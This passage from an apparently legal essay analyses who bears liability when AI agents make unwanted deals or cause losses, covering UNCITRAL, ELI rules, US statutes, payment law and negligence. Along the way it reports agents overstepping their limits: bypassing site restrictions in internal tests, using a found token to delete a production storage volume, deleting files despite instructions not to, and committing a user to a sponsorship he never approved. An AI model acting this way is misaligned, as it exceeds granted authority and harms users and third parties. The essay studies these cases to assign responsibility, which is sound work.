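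The cases come from Anthropic's own tests and internal use, so they show that such things can happen, but not how often they happen to customers. They still matter legally because, after publishing them, Anthropic would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent working around a restriction. Other developers may have the same difficulty, since they can read the report too.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Crane had drawn a similar lesson about limiting access after he lost his database. A company can run many of its tests offline, but an agent can't book a flight without web access.

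## Is the user bound by what the agent agreed to?

When an agent makes a deal that its user didn't want, the two legal questions are whose deal it was (attribution) and who has to pay for the resulting loss (liability). For example, a traveller may owe an airline for a ticket that an agent bought in the traveller's name, and still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount later, which the airline's policy did not allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded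 about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts. It also concerned a false statement by a seller's software, while the harder cases involve software that makes promises on a buyer's behalf.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws that countries can copy into their own legislation. It adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with an article-by-article Guide to Enactment (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review what it does. Under Article 5, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human checked it. Some countries already had such a rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999 as an example.

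Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's acts, such as the rules of a trading platform they both use, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the law attributes an act to the person who uses the system to perform it. A surprising outcome alone does not prevent attribution.

It can be unclear who "uses" an agent, because one company may have built it, another may run it, and someone else may have typed the request. According to the Guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the act. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties. The user doesn't need to have known about each step.

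For a plane ticket, most of these factors point to the traveller. Control points there less strongly, because the traveller may have typed ten words while the deployer decided everything else. But attributing the booking to the deployer would make the deployer the airline's customer, which none of the parties would want. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) had earlier attributed automated decisions to the system's "operator". UNCITRAL avoided that term because an operator may be an outside company that only hosts the system.

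The Model Law leaves the relationship between the user and that outside company to other law. A user who has to honour a bad deal can still bring a claim about how the company designed or ran the agent.

Article 8 is optional, and countries can leave it out. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated act if two conditions are both met:

- The person to whom the law attributes the act could not reasonably have expected it.
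- The other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Suppose a user asks for one plane ticket to a conference and the agent buys forty. The user could hardly have expected this, and an airline that sees a private customer buy forty seats under one name should realise something is wrong, so it can't hold the user to the purchase. If the agent instead buys one refundable ticket for $520 when the user would have preferred the $310 fare, the airline has no reason to suspect anything, and the user is bound by the purchase.

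The Guide makes the first condition objective. A court would consider the circumstances when the system acted, including the kind of transaction and the customs of the trade. Information about how the system works may also count, although users may not understand it. During the drafting, delegates described unexpected acts as those the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms. An awkward layover would rarely meet that description. The user doesn't have to show that the software malfunctioned, because Article 8 also covers systems that work as designed. This matters for language models, whose bad completions often involve no identifiable fault.

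Article 8 comes close to a reasonable defaults standard, but it depends on what the user could have expected rather than on whether the agent chose well. These tests can give different results. If newspapers report often enough that agents overspend, a court may decide that users should expect overspending, and users would then lose protection even though the agents had not improved. A court could avoid this by asking what users are entitled to expect. The Guide allows that reading because it connects the two conditions to fair dealing, but most of its factors concern what usually happens.

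The condition about the other party's knowledge is also a reason for agents to disclose the limits of their authority. If an agent tells a seller "I can negotiate, but my user has to approve any payment," the seller can't easily claim later that it relied on a promise to pay. The seller then has a reason to ask for the user's approval, as it would under a penalty default.

It is unclear whether any country has adopted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's table of adoptions, as of 1 September 2026, has columns only for model laws up to 2022 (UNCITRAL, 2026). In a note from May, UNCITRAL (2026) described the uptake of its electronic commerce texts as uneven and outlined a single text that would combine them, including the rules on automated contracting. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth adopted a model law in September 2025 to help its members adopt the newer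 UNCITRAL texts.

Mauritius changed its law in May with an Act that recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems" (Government Gazette of Mauritius, 2026). Australia's older section 15C uses the same term, which suggests that Mauritius was confirming that such contracts are valid. Their validity is the subject of Article 5 of the Model Law, and it doesn't settle what happens when the software does something its user didn't expect.

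### The European Law Institute's rules for consumers

UNCITRAL wrote mainly for trade, while the European Law Institute (ELI) addressed consumers in its Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts, which its members adopted in April 2025. The 25 articles are a proposal for legislators, not law. They cover both the consumer's contract with the company that supplies the assistant and the contracts the assistant helps the consumer make. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions.

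Article 6 aims to keep the consumer in control. The supplier has to build in a confirmation model or an objection model, or let consumers opt out entirely. An assistant that needs confirmation does nothing until the consumer says yes, while one that allows objections goes ahead unless the consumer says no. A one-hour objection period therefore gives no protection to someone who types a request at midnight and goes to sleep.

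Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about trading partners the suppliers know to be problematic. A conflict-of-interest rule could help Riedl and Desai's overcharged shopper, who might have no remedy under American agency law.

Under Article 22, the consumer is not responsible for an assistant's act if the assistant departed from reasonable expectations. In the ELI's summary, this depends on the assistant's behaviour, not on what the seller knew. Article 22 would therefore protect consumers much more than UNCITRAL's Article 8. If an assistant bought a consumer an unwanted $900 coffee machine, Article 22 could protect the consumer even if the shop had no way of noticing the mistake, while Article 8 would do so only if the shop should have noticed it.

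Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, objected at the European Law Institute's webinar that this may be unfair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. The objection is a good one when the trader has already spent money. A shop can usually sell a coffee machine to someone else, but a caterer can't resell a meal for fifty people. One answer is to make the assistant's supplier pay the trader, since the supplier chose the software and can spread the cost across its customers. The institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) lists suppliers' liability to third parties among the rules' subjects. Webinar participants discussed whether suppliers are best placed to avoid the risk. Tang thought some of the liability provisions were too burdensome for suppliers and likely to discourage innovation.

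Tang also questioned whether the ELI had really avoided agency law by calling assistants tools, since the rules give them features of agents. The label affects who bears the risk. If the software is just a tool, the natural starting point is that the user is responsible for everything it does. If it resembles a human agent, the user is responsible only for acts within the authority it has, or that the user has led others to believe it has. A human agent who exceeds that authority may have to compensate the other party. Software can't, so applying agency law unchanged would leave the other party with nobody to claim from. Article 22 gives the user something like the protection of agency law while still treating the assistant as a tool.

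Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission's justice department welcomed the legal certainty the rules would bring, but he thought some provisions went too far and warned that overly rigid obligations could undermine innovation. The ELI's summary does not identify the provisions he meant. If he had Article 6 in mind, the burden would depend on the transaction. Confirming a $900 purchase takes seconds, but confirming every item in a weekly grocery order would make the assistant nearly useless.

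### What counts as unexpected?

Businesses don't have to wait for legislation, because they can write their own rules into their contracts. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer draft terms for this purpose, prepared in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft, which the ELI has not approved. It contains three alternative definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

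- Under option A, the act falls outside the parameters or purposes set in the contract.
- Under option B, it was not reasonable for the parties to expect the act, given the kind of system and its purposes under the contract.
- Under option C, the act deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in the system.

Suppose a conference organiser and a software firm have a contract that lets their agents agree on event sponsorships of up to 10,000 francs each. The firm's agent then makes one of these deals:

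| Deal | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 francs, though the firm had set a budget of 2,000 | Expected | Probably expected | Unexpected |
| 8,000 francs for an event that has already ended, no budget set | Expected | Unexpected | Probably expected |
| 24,000 francs, no budget set | Unexpected | Probably unexpected | Probably expected |

Option C works well if the agent disobeys a setting, but it does little about an instruction gap, where the user has set nothing for the agent to deviate from. Vague objectives may not help either, since an agent told only to "get us noticed" has arguably met its objective by buying the sponsorship. Option C can also surprise the other party, which may be unable to see the budget. The draft partly addresses this by requiring each party to make its settings match the contract. Option A is the easiest to apply, but it depends on the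 parties having foreseen the problem when they wrote the contract. Only option B lets a judge address a foolish deal that nobody thought to forbid.

The draft also gives the parties four options for handling an unexpected outcome. In the simplest, the user isn't bound. In another, the user has to object promptly, and the two sides then review the act and may agree to cancel it. A third requires prompt notice and binds a user who stays silent. This protects the other party from learning about the problem months later, but someone has to read the agent's log.

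The remaining version lets the user either reject or accept an unexpected deal, so the user can gain from price changes without risking a loss. If an agent unexpectedly buys 500 tonnes of copper, the user can wait briefly, then keep the copper if the price has risen or reject the deal if it has fallen. The draft requires prompt notice, which limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. A fairer term would let the other party cancel too.

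### The American rules

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), 49 states have adopted it, all but New York, which has its own law. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. The official comments treat such a program as its user's tool. Their drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

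Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it, and an electronic agent can also form one with a person. *Anumati* (2026), a paper on how agents consent to the terms of online services, concludes that such contracts bind the user even if the user is unaware of them. It adds that the risk grows if a service changes its terms while the agent keeps acting under the old ones. Strictly, section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. Section 9 covers attribution, and its official comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own.

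Section 10 gives individuals a limited right to undo mistakes. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can escape the result if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also promptly notify the other side, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from it. For example, someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no review page can cancel the order. A seller can avoid this problem by adding a page where the buyer can review and confirm the order.

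The rule doesn't fit a mistake by the user's own agent, because the agent, not the user, made the error, and it was working for the user rather than the other side. The rule may fit a shop's own shopping assistant better, because that assistant is the electronic agent of another person. Even then, the user would have to persuade a court that leaving a detail out of a request was an "error", and the wording seems aimed at slips such as typing the wrong number.

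Under another part of section 10, both sides can agree on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests that a verifiable record of what a user has authorised an agent to do could serve as such a procedure. A seller could then check whether the agent had permission to spend $5,000 before accepting its order.

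In other cases, section 10 leaves errors to the ordinary law of mistake. American courts may release a party who made a serious mistake about a basic assumption of the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. They usually won't if the mistaken party took the risk. A user who knows that an agent is unreliable and gives it a credit card anyway has arguably taken that risk.

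### Whose knowledge counts?

The law of mistake depends on what people knew, which is hard to establish when software made the contract. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on Quoine's platform using a program that set its own prices. When a failure at Quoine cut off the platform's supply of outside prices, the program sold ether for about 250 times its market price in bitcoin. The buying was also automated, because the platform was forcibly closing customers' positions. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

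The court held, by four judges to one, that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. Because no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, the majority looked at what the programmer knew, starting from when he wrote the program. He had set the extreme price as a safeguard for times when market data was missing, and had not planned to exploit anyone's mistake. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades, and he thought such a trader would have seen a fundamental mistake at once.

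The majority's approach suited B2C2's program because the program was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing with the same input. Somebody had chosen the price, so the court could ask why. Nobody at a company that trains a language model chooses what the model will offer for a sponsorship next January. The Guide to UNCITRAL's Model Law reports that its drafters considered a rule inferring a person's state of mind from a system's design and how that person put it into operation, but left the matter to judges. For agents built on language models, Lord Mance's question seems easier to answer, because a court need only look at the deal itself. But it works best for absurd prices and helps much less with a deal that would have been sensible for somebody else.

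### Is the payment unauthorised?

A user may care less about the contract than about getting money back from the bank. Banks must refund many unauthorised payments, so a refund may depend on whether a purchase by the user's own agent counts as unauthorised.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer. A transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the card or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, this is true even if the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. For example, a parent who lends someone a debit card to buy $20 of groceries has no claim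 under this rule if that person spends $200.

The result seems much the same for an AI agent with a saved card. If a court treats the agent as the user's tool, the user started the payment. If the court looks for another person, it will likely be the deployer, to whom the user gave the card details. Either way, the purchase is authorised and the bank owes no refund under these rules. The result is less certain if an agent finds card details that the user never gave it, much as the PocketOS agent found its token. The user would still need to identify someone else who started the payment, because a program isn't a "person" under Regulation E.

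Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. For most online payments, the bank must also verify the payer with at least two factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to a specific amount and recipient. A user who approves a purchase this way will find it hard to argue that the payment was unauthorised, even if the agent chose the wrong product. The approval step in OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet would probably have the same effect.

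The directive has a more useful rule for payments that a user approves in advance without knowing the amount. Article 76 lets the payer recover an *authorised* payment started by or through the recipient, such as a card payment, if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. What is reasonable depends on the payer's past spending, the contract with the bank and the circumstances. The payer has eight weeks to request the refund. Legislators wrote this rule for cases like hotel bills and direct debits, but its wording could cover an agent with standing permission to pay by card.

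Suppose a user lets an agent buy groceries every week and usually spends €80. If the agent spends €600, Article 76 might give the user a refund from the bank. The result would depend on reasonable expectations, as under Article 8 of the Model Law, but the shop's knowledge would not matter. A refund doesn't cancel the sale, so the shop could still sue for the price if the order binds the user.

### Can terms of service put every act on the user?

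A company that offers an agent can write in its terms that the user is responsible for everything the agent does. Because that term applies only between the company and the user, it can stop the user from recovering a loss from the company, but it can't make the user a party to a contract with a seller who never saw the terms. The ELI's draft contract terms have the same limit, since they bind only the businesses that agree to them. A platform is in a stronger position if buyers and sellers have both accepted its rules, because Article 7 of the Model Law then allows the agent's actions to be attributed according to those rules.

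Terms can also limit how much the company has to pay. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous year, whichever was more. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription could recover at most $240 under that cap, less than half the price of the $520 ticket.

Users keep some rights whatever the terms contain. Contracts can't remove an individual's right under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act to undo an error, and American consumers can't sign away their rights under the statute behind Regulation E. In the EU, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, contrary to good faith. A term that made the consumer pay for every act of the agent, including those caused by the supplier's carelessness, would clearly be open to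 challenge. Business users get much less protection because courts expect them to read what they sign, although California, for example, doesn't let a company exclude liability for its own fraud or wilful harm.

These limits leave considerable room for terms that shift ordinary risks to the user. Such terms make more sense for matters the user controls, such as the budget or account access, than for the model's tendencies, which the deployer can test but the user can't inspect. A court could use that distinction to assess whether a term is fair, which would be close to asking whether the agent's default was reasonable.

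### The Davos deal

Under these rules, whether Heyneman is bound by the 24,000-franc sponsorship that the agent accepted depends on facts that aren't clear from the newspaper report. The table applies each rule as though it governed the contract. It assumes that the exchange was definite enough to form a contract, that the Swiss businessman could act for the organisers, and that Heyneman's instruction didn't mention money. It also assumes that the messages gave no sign that Heyneman had no budget or had not approved the deal.

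| Rule | Does Heyneman owe the 24,000 francs? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model Law, Article 7 alone | Yes, unless the law of mistake releases him | An agreed procedure that required his approval |
| Model Law with Article 8 | Probably yes | Signs in the messages that he had not approved any spending |
| ELI Model Rules, Article 22 | Probably no, if they applied, but he was acting for his business | A purchase made as a consumer |
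| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Yes, unless the law of mistake releases him | Reason for the businessman to suspect a mistake |
| *Quoine* | Probably yes | Proof that the businessman knew of the mistake |

Under Article 8, Heyneman has a fair argument about his expectations. He would presumably have refused a deal he couldn't pay for, and a request for a speaking slot doesn't obviously include buying a sponsorship. The organisers could reply that conferences often give speaking slots to sponsors, so anyone who sends an agent to negotiate for one should expect money to come up. Even if Heyneman won that argument, he would still have to show that the businessman should have known that the deal was unexpected. 24,000 francs is high for a small startup but not absurd for a corporate sponsorship, unlike a cryptocurrency trade at 250 times the market price.

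If the agent had said that it was software and needed approval for any payment, the result would probably be the opposite under Article 8 and might also change under the American law of mistake. One sentence in the agent's messages could therefore matter more than anything in Heyneman's instruction, and the deployer is best placed to make the agent include it.

The ELI's draft terms would apply only if Heyneman's company and the organisers had signed a contract containing them. He would probably lose under option C because he had set no budget, but he would have a good chance of winning under option B. Payment law doesn't help him, since the agent promised the money but never paid it.

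If Heyneman had instead told the agent to spend nothing, his position against the organisers would be barely better under Article 8 or American law, because the businessman would not have known about that private instruction. The instruction would matter much more in a claim against Shortwave, Tasklet's developer, since he could argue that its product had ignored a clear limit.

None of these rules directly covers the nearly €4,000 that Heyneman paid to attend. He made that payment himself, so there is no automated act to undo. To recover the money from Shortwave, he would have to overcome the company's terms of service and show that it had broken its contract or failed to take reasonable care.

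## What does reasonable care require of developers, deployers and users?

A claim that Shortwave failed to take reasonable care would be a *negligence* claim under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The claimant would have to prove that Shortwave owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, that this breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

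The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel backed by the Ministry of Justice, published the fullest recent account of English law in July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a 130-page statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals with unintended harm. It doesn't bind judges, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence them. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

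An employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness under a rule called vicarious liability. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in its summary of the statement that this rule doesn't extend to software, because software isn't a person. So the claimant has to find a person or company that was careless, and that carelessness often happened months before the agent did anything.

Suppose the laptop's owner sues the developer over the lost photographs. Duty is probably the easiest element to establish, since a company that sells software for deleting files knows that a careless design could destroy files its customers care about. Breach is harder, because the deletion alone doesn't prove carelessness. The owner has to name something the developer should have done, such as adding a confirmation step before the agent emptied the bin. The owner must also show that this step would have saved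 the photographs, which it wouldn't have if the owner approves every request unread. Finally, the loss must be one that a court can compensate, and family photographs have almost no market price.

In negligence, a court decides whether the people behind the software took reasonable care over how it fills gaps, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether a completion was reasonable. An agent can make a terrible choice even if its developer was careful, and a careless developer can avoid harm for years by luck.

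### How much precaution is enough?

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. Its owner had left nobody on board, although a bargee could have reported the leak in time to save it. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of taking precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

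*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a user values the attention it takes to answer a confirmation request at 20 cents. An agent is about to delete a folder, and there is a 1% chance that this will cause a $5,000 loss. The expected loss, *P* × *L*, is $50, or 250 times the burden of asking, so the agent should ask. The agent also has to pick a plane seat. There is a 30% chance that the user would prefer a different one, but the better seat is worth only 50 cents more to them. *P* × *L* is 15 cents, which is less than the burden of asking. The agent should therefore choose the seat without asking, even though it is thirty times more likely to be wrong about the seat than about the folder.

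These calculations assume that asking always works. If users catch a mistake only a fraction *c* of the time, the question is worth *c* × *P* × *L*, and *c* falls as the number of questions rises. In the earlier example of approval fatigue, a user who got 50 requests a day read one in ten, while a user who got five read four of the five. Suppose one request each day concerns the risky deletion and the others concern choices like the seat.

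| | 50 requests a day | 5 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Attention spent on reading | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Chance of catching a bad deletion | 10% | 80% |
| Expected loss avoided on the deletion | $5 | $40 |
| Expected loss that remains | $45 | $10 |

The 45 extra requests reduce the protection against a bad deletion by $35, or about 78 cents each, while a seat request can save at most 15 cents. Most of the burden of a needless question therefore comes from making the important questions less effective. By this measure, a developer whose agent asks before every step has taken less care, even though it can show a court many more warnings.

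Such numbers are rarely available in real cases. Rare completions are hard to sample, and nobody can say what the photographs were worth. English judges weigh the same factors without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the street. The House of Lords found no negligence because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years. The formula is most useful when the two sides of the inequality differ greatly, as they do for the deletion.

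Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, thinks that AI's unpredictability and opacity strain the test. He also points out that even if everyone knew the numbers, negligence would still leave the victim with any loss that reasonable care would not have prevented. In the table, the user still faces an expected loss of $10 when the developer has taken reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if careful use of agents can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

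### The exact act and the class of act

*P* is the probability of harm that a reasonable person could have estimated beforehand. Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) argues that this is a problem when people such as doctors, financial advisers and drivers of partly automated cars rely on AI to make decisions. They often can't predict the tool's errors and have limited capacity to supervise it. The software can also introduce security weaknesses into their decisions, and its errors may harm some groups more than others. Nobody is careless for failing to guard against an error that nobody could have foreseen, so Selbst expects many injured people to go without compensation.

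How serious this problem is depends on how precisely the claimant has to describe what was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them, even though nobody could have predicted the explosion.

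Nobody could have predicted the details of the PocketOS deletion, in which an agent with a login problem in a staging environment found a token for managing web domains and used it to delete a storage volume. But it was foreseeable that a coding agent would do something destructive with whatever access it had while trying to fix something else. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the UK taskforce also looks at the kind of act, so a developer may be liable for what its system does autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

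A class of failures can also be too broad. Everyone knows that software makes mistakes, so if that were enough, every failure would be foreseeable. The class should be specific enough to suggest a precaution. A developer who knows that agents sometimes delete things their users need has a reason to build an undo window, but knowing only that agents sometimes go wrong doesn't help the developer decide what to build.

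The taskforce's statement also helps defendants. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict. Developers will therefore describe the manner of failure in as much detail as they can, so that it seems hard to predict, while claimants will describe it in general terms. *Hughes* favours claimants when the harm is of an obvious kind, such as lost files, but helps them less when the kind of harm is novel.

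A developer might argue instead that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between the design and the harm. The taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child. Mandagere explains that a child's limited autonomy usually doesn't break the chain, even when the child acts deliberately, so an adult who leaves a loaded gun within reach can't escape liability by blaming the child who fires it. California has addressed the same argument by statute.

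### Custom, published policies and earlier incidents

Claimants can use other companies' practices as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but those practices don't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. A working radio would have brought a warning, but most tug owners didn't supply one. Hand, who also decided this case, held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

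Makers of AI agents have had little time to develop customs. Some products often prompt users and others never do, so it is hard to call either practice standard. Older software offers better comparisons, such as recycle bins and requests to type a project's name before deleting it. Mandagere reports that in England the taskforce expects expert evidence and industry guidance to serve as a "useful yardstick". Courts would also look at how the company tested the system, whether it took reasonable steps to choose a model, and whether it should have used AI for the task at all.

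A developer's published policy shows which risks it considered and which precautions it thought practical. OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody had thought of asking the user before a mass deletion, because its Model Spec uses almost that example. But American courts usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence rather than as the legal standard. Making every ambitious rule a legal duty would lead companies to write less ambitious ones.

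An agent's act is harder to call unforeseeable if similar incidents came before it. Crane lists several involving Cursor that preceded his own. In December 2025, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict an agent, after the agent deleted files and shut down running programs despite an instruction not to run anything. Another user had asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation. Crane was collecting evidence against Cursor's maker, and these reports don't show how often such incidents happened, but a company can be on notice of a risk without knowing its frequency.

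A company's actions after an accident are less useful to the claimant. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using a later repair to prove that the company was negligent, but allows it as evidence that the repair was feasible if the company disputes that. Without this rule, companies might hesitate to fix things while a claim was pending.

Ramakrishnan worries about a similar effect on research. A developer that investigates its model's dangerous behavior and publishes the results creates evidence that can be used against it, while one that never investigates has less evidence to disclose. This is a serious drawback because outsiders depend on developers for much of what they know about these systems. The Hand formula offers a partial answer, since testing is itself a precaution. If a week of tests would have revealed that a model tends to empty the bin without being asked, a developer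 that skipped the tests shouldn't benefit from not knowing.

### Duties and proof along the supply chain

Companies and users who have contracts with each other will mostly settle disputes under those contracts. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm summary, reports that the taskforce expects negligence to matter mainly where no contract allocates the loss. In those cases, negligence claims are more likely to succeed against companies close to the harm than against the developer of the underlying model.

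The taskforce's example is a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool probably made errors, that radiologists would struggle to notice them, and that the errors would cause harm. Many bad completions are just as hard to notice, especially when the agent breaks a constraint that nobody wrote down.

A model developer has a better defence, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that a particular one was foreseeable. Companies that deploy the model may face lawsuits from their customers, while their contracts with the developer may prevent them from passing on the cost.

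Software updates can also create a duty. The taskforce thinks an application developer is more likely to have assumed responsibility for a risk if it has pushed out updates to reduce it. This may give developers a reason not to send updates, but A&O Shearman thinks the reasons to send them are stronger, because withholding a fix makes an accident more likely and could itself be a breach.

Lawyers have drawn different conclusions from the statement about highly autonomous agents. Pinsent Masons reports that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A&O Shearman reports that courts may find it hard to hold providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops further. Both could be right, because as the user does less, the user is less likely to be at fault, but it also becomes harder to prove that the developer made a careless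 decision. A claimant who can't prove this bears the loss.

Missing records are a common obstacle. If a developer should have kept an activity log and didn't, an English court can interpret the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically. Experts can also run experiments, such as giving an agent the same incomplete instruction with and without a safeguard. Suppose they run the laptop request 200 times each way, and the agent deletes the photographs in 30 runs without a confirmation step and in 2 runs with it. The step would have prevented about 28 of the 30 deletions, or 93%, which comfortably meets the standard of "more likely than not". The experiment works only if the developer has kept the version of the model that caused the loss.

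Under the ordinary rule, an owner receives full compensation if the safeguard would probably have prevented the loss, and nothing otherwise. Herbosch suggests borrowing the *loss of chance* rule from medical malpractice, under which the claimant recovers the loss multiplied by the probability that care would have prevented it. On a $5,000 loss, an owner who had a 10% chance of reading the confirmation would receive $500 instead of nothing, and one who had an 80% chance would receive $4,000 instead of the full amount. Courts have used the rule mainly for patients, so extending it to deleted files would be a considerable step.

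Ramakrishnan proposes instead that a claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned should be able to put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A sufficiently bad completion would then itself be evidence of breach. Deleting the only copies of someone's photographs might qualify, but booking a six-hour layover would not. The proposal is much closer to a reasonable defaults standard than ordinary negligence is.

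### When the loss is only money

Courts compensate careless injury and property damage much more readily than pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan traces the American rule through two cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it during the repair. The Supreme Court refused to compensate the charterer, whose only connection to the damage was its contract with the shipowner. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's accounts, and a lender relied on them and lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because it had no special relationship with the accountants. The judges feared liability without any clear limit, since a single careless act can cost many people money.

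The car rental firms in the PocketOS case are in much the same position as the charterer, because they lost the use of a database that belonged to somebody else. They may have a claim against PocketOS under their contracts, but a negligence claim against Cursor's maker or Railway would be subject to the rule in *Robins*. Some courts are more generous. In 1979 the California Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor for profits it lost when renovations ran late, although the two had no contract. But in 2019 the same court refused to let businesses recover for trade they had lost because of a nearby gas leak.

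PocketOS would argue that its own data was property and that the agent damaged it. American courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. A federal court in Arizona treated lost computer programming as physical damage in 2000, while a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data was not tangible property. The laptop's owner faces the same uncertainty because the disk still works.

Heyneman can't make that argument because he lost only money. A court would probably limit him to a claim under his contract with Shortwave, subject to any cap on liability in its terms. English law makes an exception if the defendant has assumed responsibility for the claimant's finances, as an adviser might. An agent marketed as a personal negotiator would come closer to that exception than a general-purpose chatbot would.

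Ramakrishnan thinks the rule leaves a gap that courts should fill. He imagines that a stock trader's parrot escapes and says things that sound like investment tips. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice can't sue its owner for the loss. Under current doctrine, people defrauded by an agent can't sue the developer whose carelessness produced it, either. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have a duty to guard against releasing agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. For support, he cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court allowed fraud victims to sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee it should have known was likely to commit fraud.

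This duty would cover fraud but not most bad completions, because overspending on someone's behalf is neither a crime nor an intentional tort. Ramakrishnan more tentatively suggests another duty, covering agents that malfunction by making or accepting contract offers. His example is a customer who loses money by relying on an offer from a small business's software. If the Davos organisers had turned away another sponsor, they might use such a duty to recover their losses from Shortwave. It is less clear whether the duty would help Heyneman, since his own agent made the promise.

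### When is the user careless?

Users can be careless towards other people. Suppose a landlord tells an agent that controls a building's heating to cut the bill over a freezing weekend. The agent turns the heating off, and pipes burst in a tenant's flat. The landlord knew about the frost and could have added "but keep every flat above 10 degrees" in a few seconds. Under the Hand formula, leaving those words out looks careless, although the developer may also be at fault for letting the agent turn off the heating during a frost.

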